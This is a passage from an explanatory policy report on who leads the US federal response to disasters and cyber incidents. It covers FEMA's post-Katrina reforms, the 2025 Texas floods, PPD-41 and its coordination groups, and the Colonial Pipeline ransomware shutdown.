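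Congress had already restricted the principal federal official (PFO), whose role had confused responders in Louisiana. Under the 2006 Act, a PFO could not direct the incident command at the scene or give orders to the federal coordinating officer (FCO). The post remained under the framework, but one person should not hold both jobs in the same incident, which ruled out the government's improvised solution of giving both to Thad Allen. Congress then barred the department from paying for a PFO in any disaster declared under the Stafford Act.

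As a result, the Federal Coordinating Officer no longer competed with a Principal Federal Official (PFO) for leadership during a hurricane. But the Secretary of Homeland Security could still appoint a PFO for an incident without a Stafford Act declaration. A serious computer failure might well be such an incident, and few responders would have worked with a PFO before.

### The dual-status commander

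The argument between President Bush and Governor Blanco over the National Guard led to a more practical arrangement, the dual-status commander. This is one officer, usually from the Guard, who leads a state's Guard troops under the governor and active-duty troops under the president. The governor and the president must both agree to the appointment. Neither gives up authority, because the two forces keep separate chains of command.

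A dual-status commander must refer conflicting orders back to both the president and the governor, unlike the general in the White House's proposal to Blanco. Congress made dual-status command the "usual and customary" arrangement in a December 2011 law, which it passed without the time pressure of a hurricane.

The dual-status commander arrangement got a major test less than a year later, when Hurricane Sandy struck the north-east. Dual-status commanders served in New York and New Jersey without a public quarrel over who controlled the Guard. Coordination was still imperfect, and some active-duty forces in New York began work before they came under the commander. The arrangement cannot settle a serious disagreement between a president and a governor, since either can refuse it.

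### Deepwater Horizon

The 2006 reforms did not cover every disaster. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for 87 days. President Obama did not declare a Stafford Act disaster. The response ran under the oil-spill laws, which put the Coast Guard in charge and made BP, the company responsible for the spill, pay for the clean-up and carry out much of it. On May 1, the government named Allen, by then head of the Coast Guard, as National Incident Commander.

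Allen had much stronger legal authority than an FCO, because the oil-spill laws let the federal government direct state and private efforts instead of supporting them. State and local officials still disputed who was in charge. Governors and parish leaders on the Gulf Coast were used to the hurricane system, in which they decided what they needed and FEMA helped. Many of them ignored the spill plans and demanded their own boats and floating barriers. Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, pressed for sand barriers offshore, and Allen approved some of them at BP's expense despite experts' doubts. The presidential commission on the spill later concluded that the sand barriers had captured very little oil.

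BP also had the ships, robots and engineers needed to work on a well a mile under water, and the Coast Guard did not. For weeks officials put the leak at 5,000 barrels a day, about a tenth of the later estimate. The energy secretary, Steven Chu, eventually led a group of government scientists who checked BP's plans for closing the well. The government's clear authority could not make up for its lack of technical knowledge. A lead agency would have the same weakness in an AI incident if only the developer understood the failed system.

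### Sandy and Maria

The federal responses to Hurricane Sandy in October 2012 and Hurricane Maria in September 2017 had very different results, even though FEMA clearly led both. The rule on qualifications also seemed to be working, since both times FEMA's administrator had previously run a state emergency agency (Craig Fugate in Florida and Brock Long in Alabama).

Before Hurricane Sandy came ashore, President Obama had declared emergencies in several states and FEMA had moved supplies and staff into position. Afterwards, the Air Force flew in utility trucks from California, and the Defense Department delivered fuel to New York and New Jersey. Many people waited weeks for power or housing, but no one had to work out which agency should coordinate federal help.

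Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's electricity grid. FEMA had nearly emptied its warehouse on the island two weeks earlier, after Hurricane Irma, and many of its staff were still working on Hurricane Harvey in Texas. By October, more than half of the staff FEMA had deployed across the country were doing jobs they were not fully qualified for. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated that about 2,975 people died because of the storm, mostly in the months that followed.

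Most of these failures came from shortages, distance and a weak grid, which a clearer lead would not have fixed. Repairing the grid was an exception. It was the most important task, but nobody had settled in advance who would do it, even though the lead agency was undisputed. The local utility did not immediately call on mainland power companies for help, and FEMA gave much of the work to the Army Corps of Engineers, whose usual emergency job was installing generators. It took about 11 months to reconnect nearly all customers.

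The comparison is limited because Sandy hit wealthy states that could receive help by road. But it suggests the 2006 reforms worked best where states were already strong.

### The Secretary's approvals and the Texas floods

On June 11, 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ordered that she personally approve every grant or contract in her department over $100,000. FEMA spends far more than that on almost any disaster. Previously, FEMA itself approved even projects above $1 million and notified the department, Congress and the White House. The order gave the Secretary much of the Federal Coordinating Officer's power to commit disaster money quickly.

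Flash floods hit central Texas early on July 4 and killed more than 130 people. In the past, FEMA would have moved specialist search and rescue teams closer to the area before the state asked for them. Cohen and Williams reported for CNN, in *FEMA’s response to Texas flood slowed by Noem’s cost controls*, that this time FEMA officials realised they needed Noem's approval, which she gave on July 7, more than 72 hours after the flooding began.

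Democratic staff on the Senate homeland security committee (HSGAC) confirmed the date from an internal list of spending requests provided by whistleblowers. The list also showed that a call-centre contract reached the department on July 3 and was pending until July 10. News reports suggested that FEMA answered only about 15,000 of 55,000 calls from July 6 to July 10.

The department denied that the rule had slowed the response. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, said the department had used other rescue teams first, including some from the Coast Guard, and that Noem approved FEMA's requests as the need arose. A Texas official told Cohen and Williams the state had dealt with FEMA as it always did and had considerable resources of its own.

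There is good evidence of the delay, but little evidence that it caused deaths. The river rose more than 23 feet in under an hour, before dawn, so even teams sent later that day would have been too late for many of the victims. The unanswered calls more clearly harmed survivors who needed money and shelter. FEMA officials warned that the delays could have been worse in a disaster covering several states.

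The rule also slowed FEMA's work elsewhere. Of the 1,062 requests on the list, the Minority staff counted 1,034 as delayed or still pending on September 8. Noem had approved only about 13%, after an average of three weeks. The staff had a political interest in criticising Noem, but their figures came from the department's own records. The staff argued that the rule broke the 2006 Act by reducing FEMA's capability.

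Chertoff's mistake in Katrina was making important decisions late, whereas Noem's rule took routine decisions away from the people who could have made them quickly. In both cases, the plans named a lead, but that lead could not act without the Secretary.

### FEMA in 2026

A federal court ruling suggests that the 2006 protections have some force. In April 2025, FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, announced the end of BRIC, a grant programme that helps communities prepare for disasters. In *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stearns (2025) ruled the termination unlawful because it substantially reduced FEMA's functions. FEMA reopened applications for $1 billion in grants on March 25, 2026 (GlobeSt, 2026), after states had waited almost a year. A lawsuit can therefore protect a programme, but it is far too slow to help during an emergency.

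The rule on qualifications was easier to avoid. Several people ran FEMA in succession from January 2025 without Senate confirmation, some as "Senior Official Performing the Duties" of administrator. Stearns noted doubts about whether two of these appointments were legal but did not settle the question.

President Trump dismissed Noem in March 2026. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, withdrew the $100,000 rule on April 1, when about $2.2 billion for recovery and future protection was awaiting approval, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). Mullin withdrew the rule under the same authority Noem had used to impose it, and a later Secretary could bring it back.

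Trump had suggested abolishing FEMA, and in January 2025 he created a FEMA Review Council to study its future. The council planned to discuss its conclusions in December, but officials abruptly cancelled the meeting amid reports that Noem's office had heavily edited the draft, according to Smart Cities Dive. The final report, which the council approved on May 7, 2026, did not recommend abolition, as E&E News' *Trump gets his chance to upend FEMA* notes. Its main proposals would change who pays for a disaster more than who leads the response. They would make it harder for states to qualify for aid, pay them faster in lump sums and give them more control over the money.

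In August the Senate confirmed Hamilton as FEMA's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term. The administration had fired him in 2025 after he publicly opposed eliminating the agency (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA*). Local governments welcomed a permanent leader, and Fugate said that acting heads had been unable to start new programmes. Montano (2026), a disaster researcher, argued in the newsletter *Disasterology* that Hamilton was unqualified under the 2006 standard and that Congress should impeach him.

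Hamilton took over an agency whose staff had fallen by 22% since January 2025, to 20,300 (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). In October he told states to prepare to handle most disasters themselves (Williams, 2026, *FEMA Chief Tells States*). FEMA remained the federal coordinator for declared disasters, but with fewer people and less certainty about when it would help.

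### Should FEMA leave Homeland Security?

The main bill to make FEMA independent is the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, which has sponsors from both parties. A House committee approved it in September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a Senate version by May 2026. *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the full House had not voted on the bill by mid-July. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a more radical plan from Delia Ramirez, a House Democrat, to split the whole Department of Homeland Security into separate agencies.

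Supporters of an independent FEMA can point to Katrina and Texas, where an extra layer of management slowed decisions. An independent administrator would report to the president and control FEMA's spending. FEMA would also be less exposed to the Department of Homeland Security's other disputes. A funding fight shut down the department for more than six weeks in early 2026. Disaster relief has its own fund, but the fund was running low and its new money was held up in the department's budget bill.

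One argument for keeping FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security is that it sits alongside other useful resources there, such as the Coast Guard. The Senate committee also worried that removing FEMA would again separate planning for terrorism from planning for other disasters. If FEMA were independent, it and CISA would have different leaders in an emergency that began with a computer system. Presidents have also continued to rely on FEMA while it has been inside the department. In March 2020, for example, it took over the lead for COVID-19 from Health and Human Services.

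FEMA needs more than independence to perform well. It was independent both when it responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and when it had a much better reputation later that decade under James Lee Witt, an experienced director. Leaving the Department of Homeland Security would not protect it from the president either. The Stafford Act gives the president the decision to grant or deny aid, whether or not FEMA is part of the department. According to Frank, Trump denied aid in July 2026 to four Democratic-led states that met the federal requirements.

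The Texas floods are a strong reason to end the Secretary's control over emergency spending. Congress could do that without moving FEMA out of DHS, by letting the administrator and federal coordinating officers commit disaster money without the Secretary's approval. That would fix the most clearly documented delay, but the Secretary would keep the overall lead.

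## Who leads in a cyber incident: the 2016 presidential directive

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) on July 26, 2016. By then the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies all worked on computer intrusions, and a hacked company could not easily tell which to contact. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said the directive would help answer a question she heard too often, "who do I call for help?", MeriTalk reported. PPD-41 split the work among three lead agencies and put none of them above the others, whereas after Katrina Congress had tried to leave one federal official in charge of a disaster on the ground.

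### Three lead agencies

Under the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the federal response to a significant incident has three parts, which go on at the same time:

- Threat response means investigating the attack, collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and disrupting further attacks. The FBI leads it for the Justice Department.
- Asset response means giving victims technical help to protect and restore their systems, and finding others with the same weakness. The Department of Homeland Security leads it, now through CISA.
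- Intelligence support means analysing the threat and working out what the government still does not know. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, leads it.

A federal agency hit by a cyber incident also manages the effects on its own work. A private company does the same, and the government is usually not involved. The sector risk management agency, the department responsible for an industry (such as Energy for fuel and power), tries to find out how badly the incident has disrupted that industry.

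The split between threat and asset response resembles the 1995 division between crisis and consequence management. But under PPD-41 the FBI and CISA both start at once, with no overall lead to pass from one to the other. Officials therefore don't have to guess the cause of an incident before choosing a lead, as they had to after TWA 800.

The FBI may still want to watch an intruder for a while when CISA wants to get the intruder out. PPD-41 tells agencies to balance the investigation against the victim's need to return to normal, but it does not say which agency decides.

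### The severity scale

The government rates cyber incidents from 0 to 5. The descriptions below largely follow CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which use the same levels.

| Level | Name | Likely effect on health, safety, security or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None of consequence |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely |
| 2 | Medium | Possible |
| 3 | High | Demonstrable harm likely |
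| 4 | Severe | Significant harm likely |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to infrastructure on a wide scale, to stable government or to lives |

An incident is "significant" at level 3 or above. The harm can also be to foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. The definition does not require an attacker, so an accident or an unexploited software flaw could qualify.

*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) criticised PPD-41 for providing no standard method of ranking incidents by severity, which leaves officials to improvise each time. Many departments have since written more detailed scales for their own industries. Those should help within a single industry, but they may make it harder to rate an incident that affects several.

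Under CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), the agencies in the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials, would have to agree on the level. If they could not, the National Security Council would decide.

### How a Cyber UCG starts and ends

The Cyber Response Group sets policy. For a particular incident, the government can also form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG), a temporary body in which the agencies plan their operations together. This can happen in three ways:

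- The Cyber Response Group or one of the National Security Council's two senior committees orders it.
- Two or more of the agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group request it.
- A significant incident affects a company on a list that the Homeland Security Secretary keeps, of infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. In that case the government must form a UCG.

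A rating of "significant" therefore does not lead to a UCG automatically, although some accounts of the directive assume that it does.

The three lead agencies normally belong to the Unified Coordination Group (UCG), along with the departments for any affected industries. States, companies and foreign governments can join if the incident calls for it. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the UCG dissolves once the agencies can return to their normal procedures or only one of them is still needed. The Cyber Response Group then receives a review within 30 days, but there is no requirement to publish it.

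The response plan covers only the computer side of an incident, so a cyberattack that causes physical damage could produce a second group, under the 2003 directive HSPD-5, to deal with the physical effects. The annex requires the two groups to combine but does not specify who would lead the combined group.

### SolarWinds, December 2020

Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers used the software, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and many companies. They went undetected for roughly nine months, until the security company FireEye noticed unusual activity on its own network.

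On December 13, 2020, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected software. Three days later, the National Security Council formed a UCG that included CISA, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. The group briefed Congress, and in January it said publicly that the hackers were probably Russian. CISA helped agencies examine their systems while the FBI looked for more victims.

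*Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025), a US Army War College article, criticises this response for having no overall lead. PPD-41 had expected the White House's cybersecurity coordinator to chair the Cyber Response Group, but John Bolton, then national security adviser, abolished that post in 2018. In February 2021, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the response was disorganised and asked for somebody to take charge. That month the White House said that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was leading it, which gave the response an appointed coordinator that the system had been designed to work without.

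The UCG stood down on April 19, 2021. According to Ihme and colleagues, no federal body coordinated the response after that, and a month later most agencies had not filed the legally required reports on the breach. State and local governments had little or no access to federal help.

It is harder to show that the missing lead made the damage worse. The hackers had done most of their spying before anyone in government knew about them, and a clearer command structure would not have found them. CISA issued its most urgent order before the UCG existed, and it did not need the group's agreement because the law lets it give civilian agencies binding instructions about computer security.

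### Microsoft Exchange, March 2021

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Other groups soon began exploiting them too, and tens of thousands of organisations were at risk, many of them small businesses and local governments without security staff. The United States later blamed the initial attacks on hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

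The White House formed a second UCG while the first was still working on SolarWinds. It had the same core agencies, but private companies, including Microsoft, took part for the first time. This was useful because Microsoft understood the software and could reach its customers directly. The White House credited the arrangement with speeding up a Microsoft tool that protected a server with one click. CISA tracked how many servers remained exposed, which showed the group whether its efforts were working.

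In April the FBI obtained a court's permission to enter hundreds of private computers and delete programs that the hackers had left behind. Helping victims secure their systems sounds like asset response, but the FBI, which leads threat response, did the work because only a law enforcement agency could get the warrant. Neither the FBI nor the agency that leads asset response seems to have treated this as interfering with the other's job.

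GAO reviewed both responses in January 2022. Agencies told GAO that a central forum had improved coordination and that working with companies had made the response more efficient. They also said that sharing information with each other was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had not kept the logs investigators needed.

### Salt Typhoon, 2024

The third case tested how well a UCG could deal with companies that had to remove the attackers themselves. In autumn 2024, officials revealed that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telephone and internet companies. The hackers collected call records, listened to some conversations and reached systems that the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. By the end of the year, officials had counted nine companies as victims.

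The Washington Post reported in October that the White House had formed a UCG. The FBI and CISA were again central to the response, with help from the intelligence agencies. The FBI investigated and notified people whose communications the hackers had taken. In early December, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published advice on securing telephone networks. Officials could not say at that point when the companies would be free of the intruders.

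The government had little power to hurry the telephone companies. CISA can advise a private telephone company but cannot order it to replace equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates these companies, is not a regular member of the Cyber Response Group under PPD-41 and attends only if the group's chair invites it. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling that November, after its leadership changed.

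Nobody completed an independent public review like GAO's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that studied major cyber incidents, had begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, before they could report. There is much less evidence about this UCG than about the first two, so it is hard to know whether the agencies worked well together.

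### A major attack without a UCG

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the country. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals could not get paid. Ihme and colleagues report that hospital systems were losing about $100 million a day in early March, and that the company eventually notified an estimated 190 million people that the attackers had taken their data.

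The government did not form a UCG for the attack on Change Healthcare, nor had it done so for the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021. The Change Healthcare attack seems to have met the definition of a significant incident, since it harmed the economy and public health. CISA probably lacked the information to declare it one, partly because the company was slow to share details. The Department of Health and Human Services worked with the FBI and CISA, but PPD-41 gave it no authority to lead them.

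This is a more serious weakness than friction inside a UCG. Coordination depends on somebody first recognising that an incident is serious enough to need it, and the victim may hold the facts needed to decide that.

### Coordination without command

Critics of PPD-41 mainly object that a UCG can coordinate agencies but cannot command them. The directive explicitly leaves each agency in control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise, and the UCG does not change anyone's legal authority. Ihme and colleagues want one permanent lead agency for cyber incidents, whose role would not depend on a "significant" rating or on which agency heard about the incident first.

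Victims may also still be unsure whom to call. In *Public Comment on the National Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan*, Montgomery, Fixler and Ma (2025) asked CISA to specify whether CISA, the FBI or the department for the affected industry was the main contact for states and companies seeking help. Monaco had said more than eight years earlier that the directive would settle that question. Their comment for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was otherwise favourable to the draft plan.

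Defenders of the arrangement answer that no single agency has all the powers and skills needed in a serious incident. The FBI can obtain warrants and make arrests, CISA can give technical help without treating the victim as a witness, and intelligence agencies can collect information abroad. Putting one agency in charge would not give it the others' powers. The agencies can take a dispute to the Cyber Response Group and then to the National Security Council.

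The record gives this reply some support. No well-documented decision in the SolarWinds or Exchange cases came late because two agencies both claimed it. The complaints were about slow information sharing, missing records and a lack of follow-up, and a permanent coordinator could help most with follow-up. But neither attack endangered lives within hours. Sending a dispute to a White House committee may work well during an investigation that lasts weeks, but badly if hospitals are losing their systems the same day.

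### The directive and CISA in 2026

PPD-41 appears to have remained in force in late 2026, but the Trump administration planned to re-examine it while carrying out a new cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. The strategy came out on March 6, 2026. No replacement for the directive seems to have followed, though one could exist, because presidents keep some security directives secret. The response plan also dates from 2016, and CISA does not appear to have finished the update it circulated in December 2024.

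CISA has changed more than the rules have, losing about a third of its staff in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the regional employees who work with infrastructure operators were among the hardest hit. They are the people a small hospital or water company would be most likely to know before an attack. The cuts probably matter most for victims that can't hire private specialists, as large companies can.

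The cuts also make it harder to help several industries at once. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told CyberScoop that the government must accept that some infrastructure is less important than the rest, and work out how to apply that in a cyber crisis. He prioritised filling vacancies in cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications over reaching an overall staffing target. *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, published by BISI, warned that the administration's ambitions had outgrown its capacity to carry them out. It also criticised the delay to a rule requiring infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. Those reports would give CISA some of the information it lacked about Change Healthcare.

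In October 2026, CISA published a strategy for the years to 2030. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described it as ambitious for an agency still recovering from the cuts. CISA also set a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities. On November 2, Andersen sent an internal memo to CISA's leaders. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reported that Andersen used the memo to make leading national cyber defence a top priority and to tell staff to study how a failure in one industry could spread to another. The memo also listed what senior officials would need to know, including how well CISA could respond. It sets CISA's own priorities but cannot give the agency authority over the FBI or private companies.

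It is unclear whether the government convened a Cyber UCG for any incident in 2026, including the two critical flaws found that October in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. PPD-41 would have allowed a UCG for those flaws before any attack, because its definition of an incident covers flaws that an attacker could exploit.

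## The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021

On May 7, 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company discovered ransomware on its computers. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that the victim cannot use them without paying for a key. Colonial shut down its whole pipeline the same day. The pipeline runs 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and carries about 45% of the fuel the East Coast uses. The government formed no Cyber UCG. The White House put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge of the federal response, although TSA oversaw pipeline security.

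### Six days without the pipeline

The attackers used DarkSide, ransomware that one criminal group developed and let others use for a share of the ransom. It encrypted files on Colonial's business network. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), Colonial worried that the ransomware might spread to the separate systems that control the pipeline, although nobody had identified a route between them. As a precaution, operators disconnected the two networks, which effectively stopped the flow of fuel. Fortune (2021) reported that Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators he had feared far worse consequences if he had kept the pipeline running.

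Blount decided to pay the ransom on May 7, and the company sent the attackers $4.4 million the next day. The FBI discourages such payments because they encourage more attacks. In June the Justice Department announced that the FBI had recovered about $2.3 million of the money, according to CBS News.

Some smaller branch lines were working again by May 9, and on May 13 Colonial announced that it had restarted the entire system. Supplies took several more days to return to normal. Meanwhile, much of the eastern United States had fuel shortages, and panic buying made them worse.

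### Five agencies and one pipeline

At least five agencies had a significant part in the response.

| Agency | Normal responsibility | Part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| TSA | Pipeline security, including cybersecurity | Helped brief other pipeline companies |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (Transportation Department) | Pipeline safety | Relaxed staffing rules so that Colonial could run parts of the system by hand |
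| DOE | Energy supply | Led the response and estimated shortages |
| CISA | Technical help against cyberattacks | Warned other companies and studied the effects on other industries |
| FBI | Criminal investigation | Identified DarkSide and recovered part of the ransom |

Congress had created this arrangement through a series of laws. The Transportation Department was originally responsible for both the safety and security of pipelines. Congress gave the security work to TSA in 2001 and moved TSA to the new Department of Homeland Security soon afterwards. A 2015 law then made DOE the lead agency for security in the energy sector. As a result, the pipeline was part of the transportation sector and its fuel part of the energy sector.

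Authority and expertise also lay with different agencies. TSA could have written binding security rules for pipelines, but it relied on voluntary guidelines, which both the agency and the industry considered sufficient. Its pipeline security staff had shrunk to one person in 2014, and none of the five it had in February 2019 specialised in cybersecurity. CISA had the specialists but no power to make a pipeline company accept their help.

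### Why the Energy Department led

On May 10 Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a deputy national security adviser, told reporters that DOE was "the lead agency for incident response in this case". The Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021) explains that DOE led because the incident affected energy supplies.

The Department of Energy (DOE) was a sensible choice to lead the federal response, given the problem the public faced. Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* reported that Colonial had turned down federal help with its computers, so the government's most urgent job was to get fuel to the affected states by other means. DOE had a legal role coordinating the response to energy emergencies, and its analysts could estimate where fuel would run short and whether trucks or ships could replace the pipeline.

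Sherwood-Randall did not mention TSA when she listed the agencies involved, and the White House does not seem to have explained why. The omission may mean little, because the written list that the White House (2021) published the next day mostly named whole departments. It included Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, and mentioned CISA as part of it. TSA also joined CISA and the pipeline safety regulator on a call to brief pipeline companies. But TSA had little to offer in the emergency itself. It had expanded its pipeline security team to 34 positions, not all of them filled, and in an internal assessment completed that month, it acknowledged a shortage of qualified cybersecurity staff.

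According to the Congressional Research Service, there was no UCG because the attack affected only one company, unlike the SolarWinds breach. That reason is weak because PPD-41 defines a significant incident by its likely harm and sets no minimum number of victims. At a June 2021 hearing, Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House homeland security committee, complained that the government had not classed the attack as significant despite its obvious effects (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline*, 2021). The shutdown seems to have met the definition, since it disrupted fuel supplies across a large part of the country.

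The White House's improvised group did much of what a UCG would have done. It also included agencies that a purely technical response might have left out, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Treasury. One disadvantage was that the group was not subject to PPD-41's requirement for a review within 30 days.

Members of both parties objected at the hearing that the White House had passed over CISA and TSA. Yvette Clarke, a Democrat who chaired one of the two subcommittees involved, said the administration seemed to have departed from its own cyber response plan in several ways and asked why. The committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, so its members had an interest in keeping pipeline work there. But Clarke's question was fair, because companies and agencies can't rehearse a plan that the White House may replace during an emergency.

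Choosing DOE bypassed the agencies the plans would have suggested, but the decision was public and came on the third day after the attack. There is no sign that CISA or TSA contested it while the pipeline was closed.

### How the news reached CISA

Blount said one of his first calls was to the FBI, which told him it would arrange a call with CISA later that day, according to MeriTalk's *Colonial Pipeline CEO Credits Collaboration for DoJ Retrieval of Part of Ransom*. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, confirmed to a Senate committee on May 11 that the FBI had brought in his agency and that Colonial had not contacted CISA directly.

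The FBI was a reasonable place to report a crime. PPD-41 directs whichever agency first hears of an incident to notify the others, and the FBI appears to have done so promptly. Colonial had no legal duty to tell CISA. TSA's guidelines recommended, but did not require, that pipeline companies report attacks to TSA as soon as possible.

The technical evidence took much longer to reach CISA. Four days after Colonial discovered the attack, Wales told the senators that CISA still lacked technical information about it (Barr, 2021, *CISA yet to obtain 'technical information' on Colonial Pipeline hack*). Colonial provided some late on May 12.

 

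At a George Washington University event on May 13, Wales said the timing mattered because another company might already have the same ransomware, not yet activated, on its network (Behr and Vasquez, *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight*, 2021). Even a couple of days could determine whether that company found it in time.

The delay probably did limited damage in this case. The FBI had investigated DarkSide before and had already sent infrastructure companies an alert listing technical signs of an infection. CISA and the FBI published joint advice within four days of the attack and later added details from Colonial's network. No other company is known to have suffered because the evidence came late.

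The delay also seems to have had more to do with Colonial than with rivalry between agencies, although it is unclear how much the FBI knew about the intrusion before May 12. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Blount said he declined CISA's help because Colonial had already hired three private security firms, Mandiant, Dragos and Black Hills. He thought smaller companies would benefit more from CISA's help. His decision may have been right for Colonial, but CISA also needs evidence from one victim to protect others. During the anthrax attacks, the CDC needed evidence held by the FBI, but in this case the evidence was in the hands of a private company. No federal agency had a clear right to demand it quickly.

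### What the overlap cost

Agencies had taken or prepared most of the emergency measures by the evening of May 11, each under its own powers:

- EPA consulted DOE and then temporarily relaxed a fuel standard in parts of three states and Washington, DC.
- The Transportation Department let fuel truck drivers in 18 states and Washington work longer hours.
- The pipeline safety regulator said it would not penalise Colonial for using emergency staff who lacked the usual qualifications.
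- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate energy markets, prepared to order Colonial to send fuel first to the places that needed it most.

Shipping fuel by sea required two departments to cooperate. The Jones Act generally reserves transport between American ports for American ships. The Transportation Department had to find out whether enough of those ships were available, but only Homeland Security could waive the law. Homeland Security approved two waivers, according to the Department of Energy.

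There is no good evidence that disagreement between agencies over who was in charge delayed any of these decisions. Putting DOE or TSA in sole charge would not have given either the power to issue all the waivers. The quick restart is weaker evidence of good coordination, because it depended mainly on Colonial and its contractors. The emergency was also short and involved one company.

The divided responsibilities probably did more harm before the attack. TSA had asked Colonial at least 13 times to take part in security assessments, some of which covered its computers. Colonial put them off, citing COVID-19, and did not agree to a cybersecurity assessment until three weeks after the attack. The attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, a weakness that a careful review might have found. But TSA had chosen not to require the assessments, and a single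 agency with the same preference for voluntary rules might have done no better.

A longer shutdown of a natural gas pipeline would have tested the arrangement much harder. Behr and Vasquez point out that gas generated about 40% of American electricity and that many power plants receive it only as they need it. FERC enforced cybersecurity rules for the high-voltage grid, but the pipelines supplying those plants had only TSA's guidelines. If a gas pipeline failed in winter, officials might have to choose between heating homes and generating power, and a dispute over who should decide could quickly become dangerous.

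### Binding rules for pipelines

TSA issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines on May 27, only 20 days after the attack. It used an existing power to issue urgent security directives without the usual public consultation. Operators of the most important pipelines had to:

- appoint a cybersecurity coordinator who could be reached at any hour;
- report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours;
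- compare their defences with TSA's guidelines within 30 days and plan how to fix any gaps.

TSA said every company covered by the directive completed the assessment on time. News of the Colonial attack had taken a roundabout route. Under the reporting rule, companies now had to report directly to CISA, which had the technical experts and passed the information to TSA.

A second directive, in July, required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of how each company's networks fitted together. CISA advised TSA on the technical content, which partly made up for TSA's lack of specialists. Some in the industry complained that the rules were too prescriptive and that TSA had not consulted them enough. TSA rewrote the directive in 2022 to give companies more freedom in how they met its goals.

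The attack also revived a proposal to move pipeline security from TSA to DOE. Two FERC commissioners had argued in 2018 that the job belonged with an agency that understood energy and had enough resources. One of them, Neil Chatterjee, repeated the call the day after the shutdown. Supporters could point to TSA's small staff and to the White House's decision to rely on DOE.

Opponents answered that Homeland Security already had the legal authority and, in CISA, the technical skill. Carlos Gimenez, the senior Republican on the House transportation security subcommittee, argued that ransomware affects computer systems in much the same way in every industry. Eric Goldstein of CISA agreed that it could affect an organisation in any sector.

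Both sides had a good argument, but about different jobs. Managing a fuel shortage requires understanding energy markets, while preventing an intrusion depends more on understanding computer networks. TSA kept responsibility for pipeline security. Moving it to DOE would have put the regulator and the energy lead in one department, but a company under attack would still have had to deal separately with CISA and the FBI.

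### The 2022 reporting law

Congress tried to solve the information problem for other industries with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on March 15, 2022. Covered companies will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect.

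CISA proposed the reporting rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. Many companies and trade groups wanted it to cover fewer organisations and fit better with other reporting requirements. CISA planned more public meetings for spring 2026, but the lapse in Homeland Security's funding delayed them until June, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The final version went to the White House for review on October 1. It was still there on November 10, Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than five years after the Colonial attack, most infrastructure companies still had no general duty to report a cyberattack to CISA.

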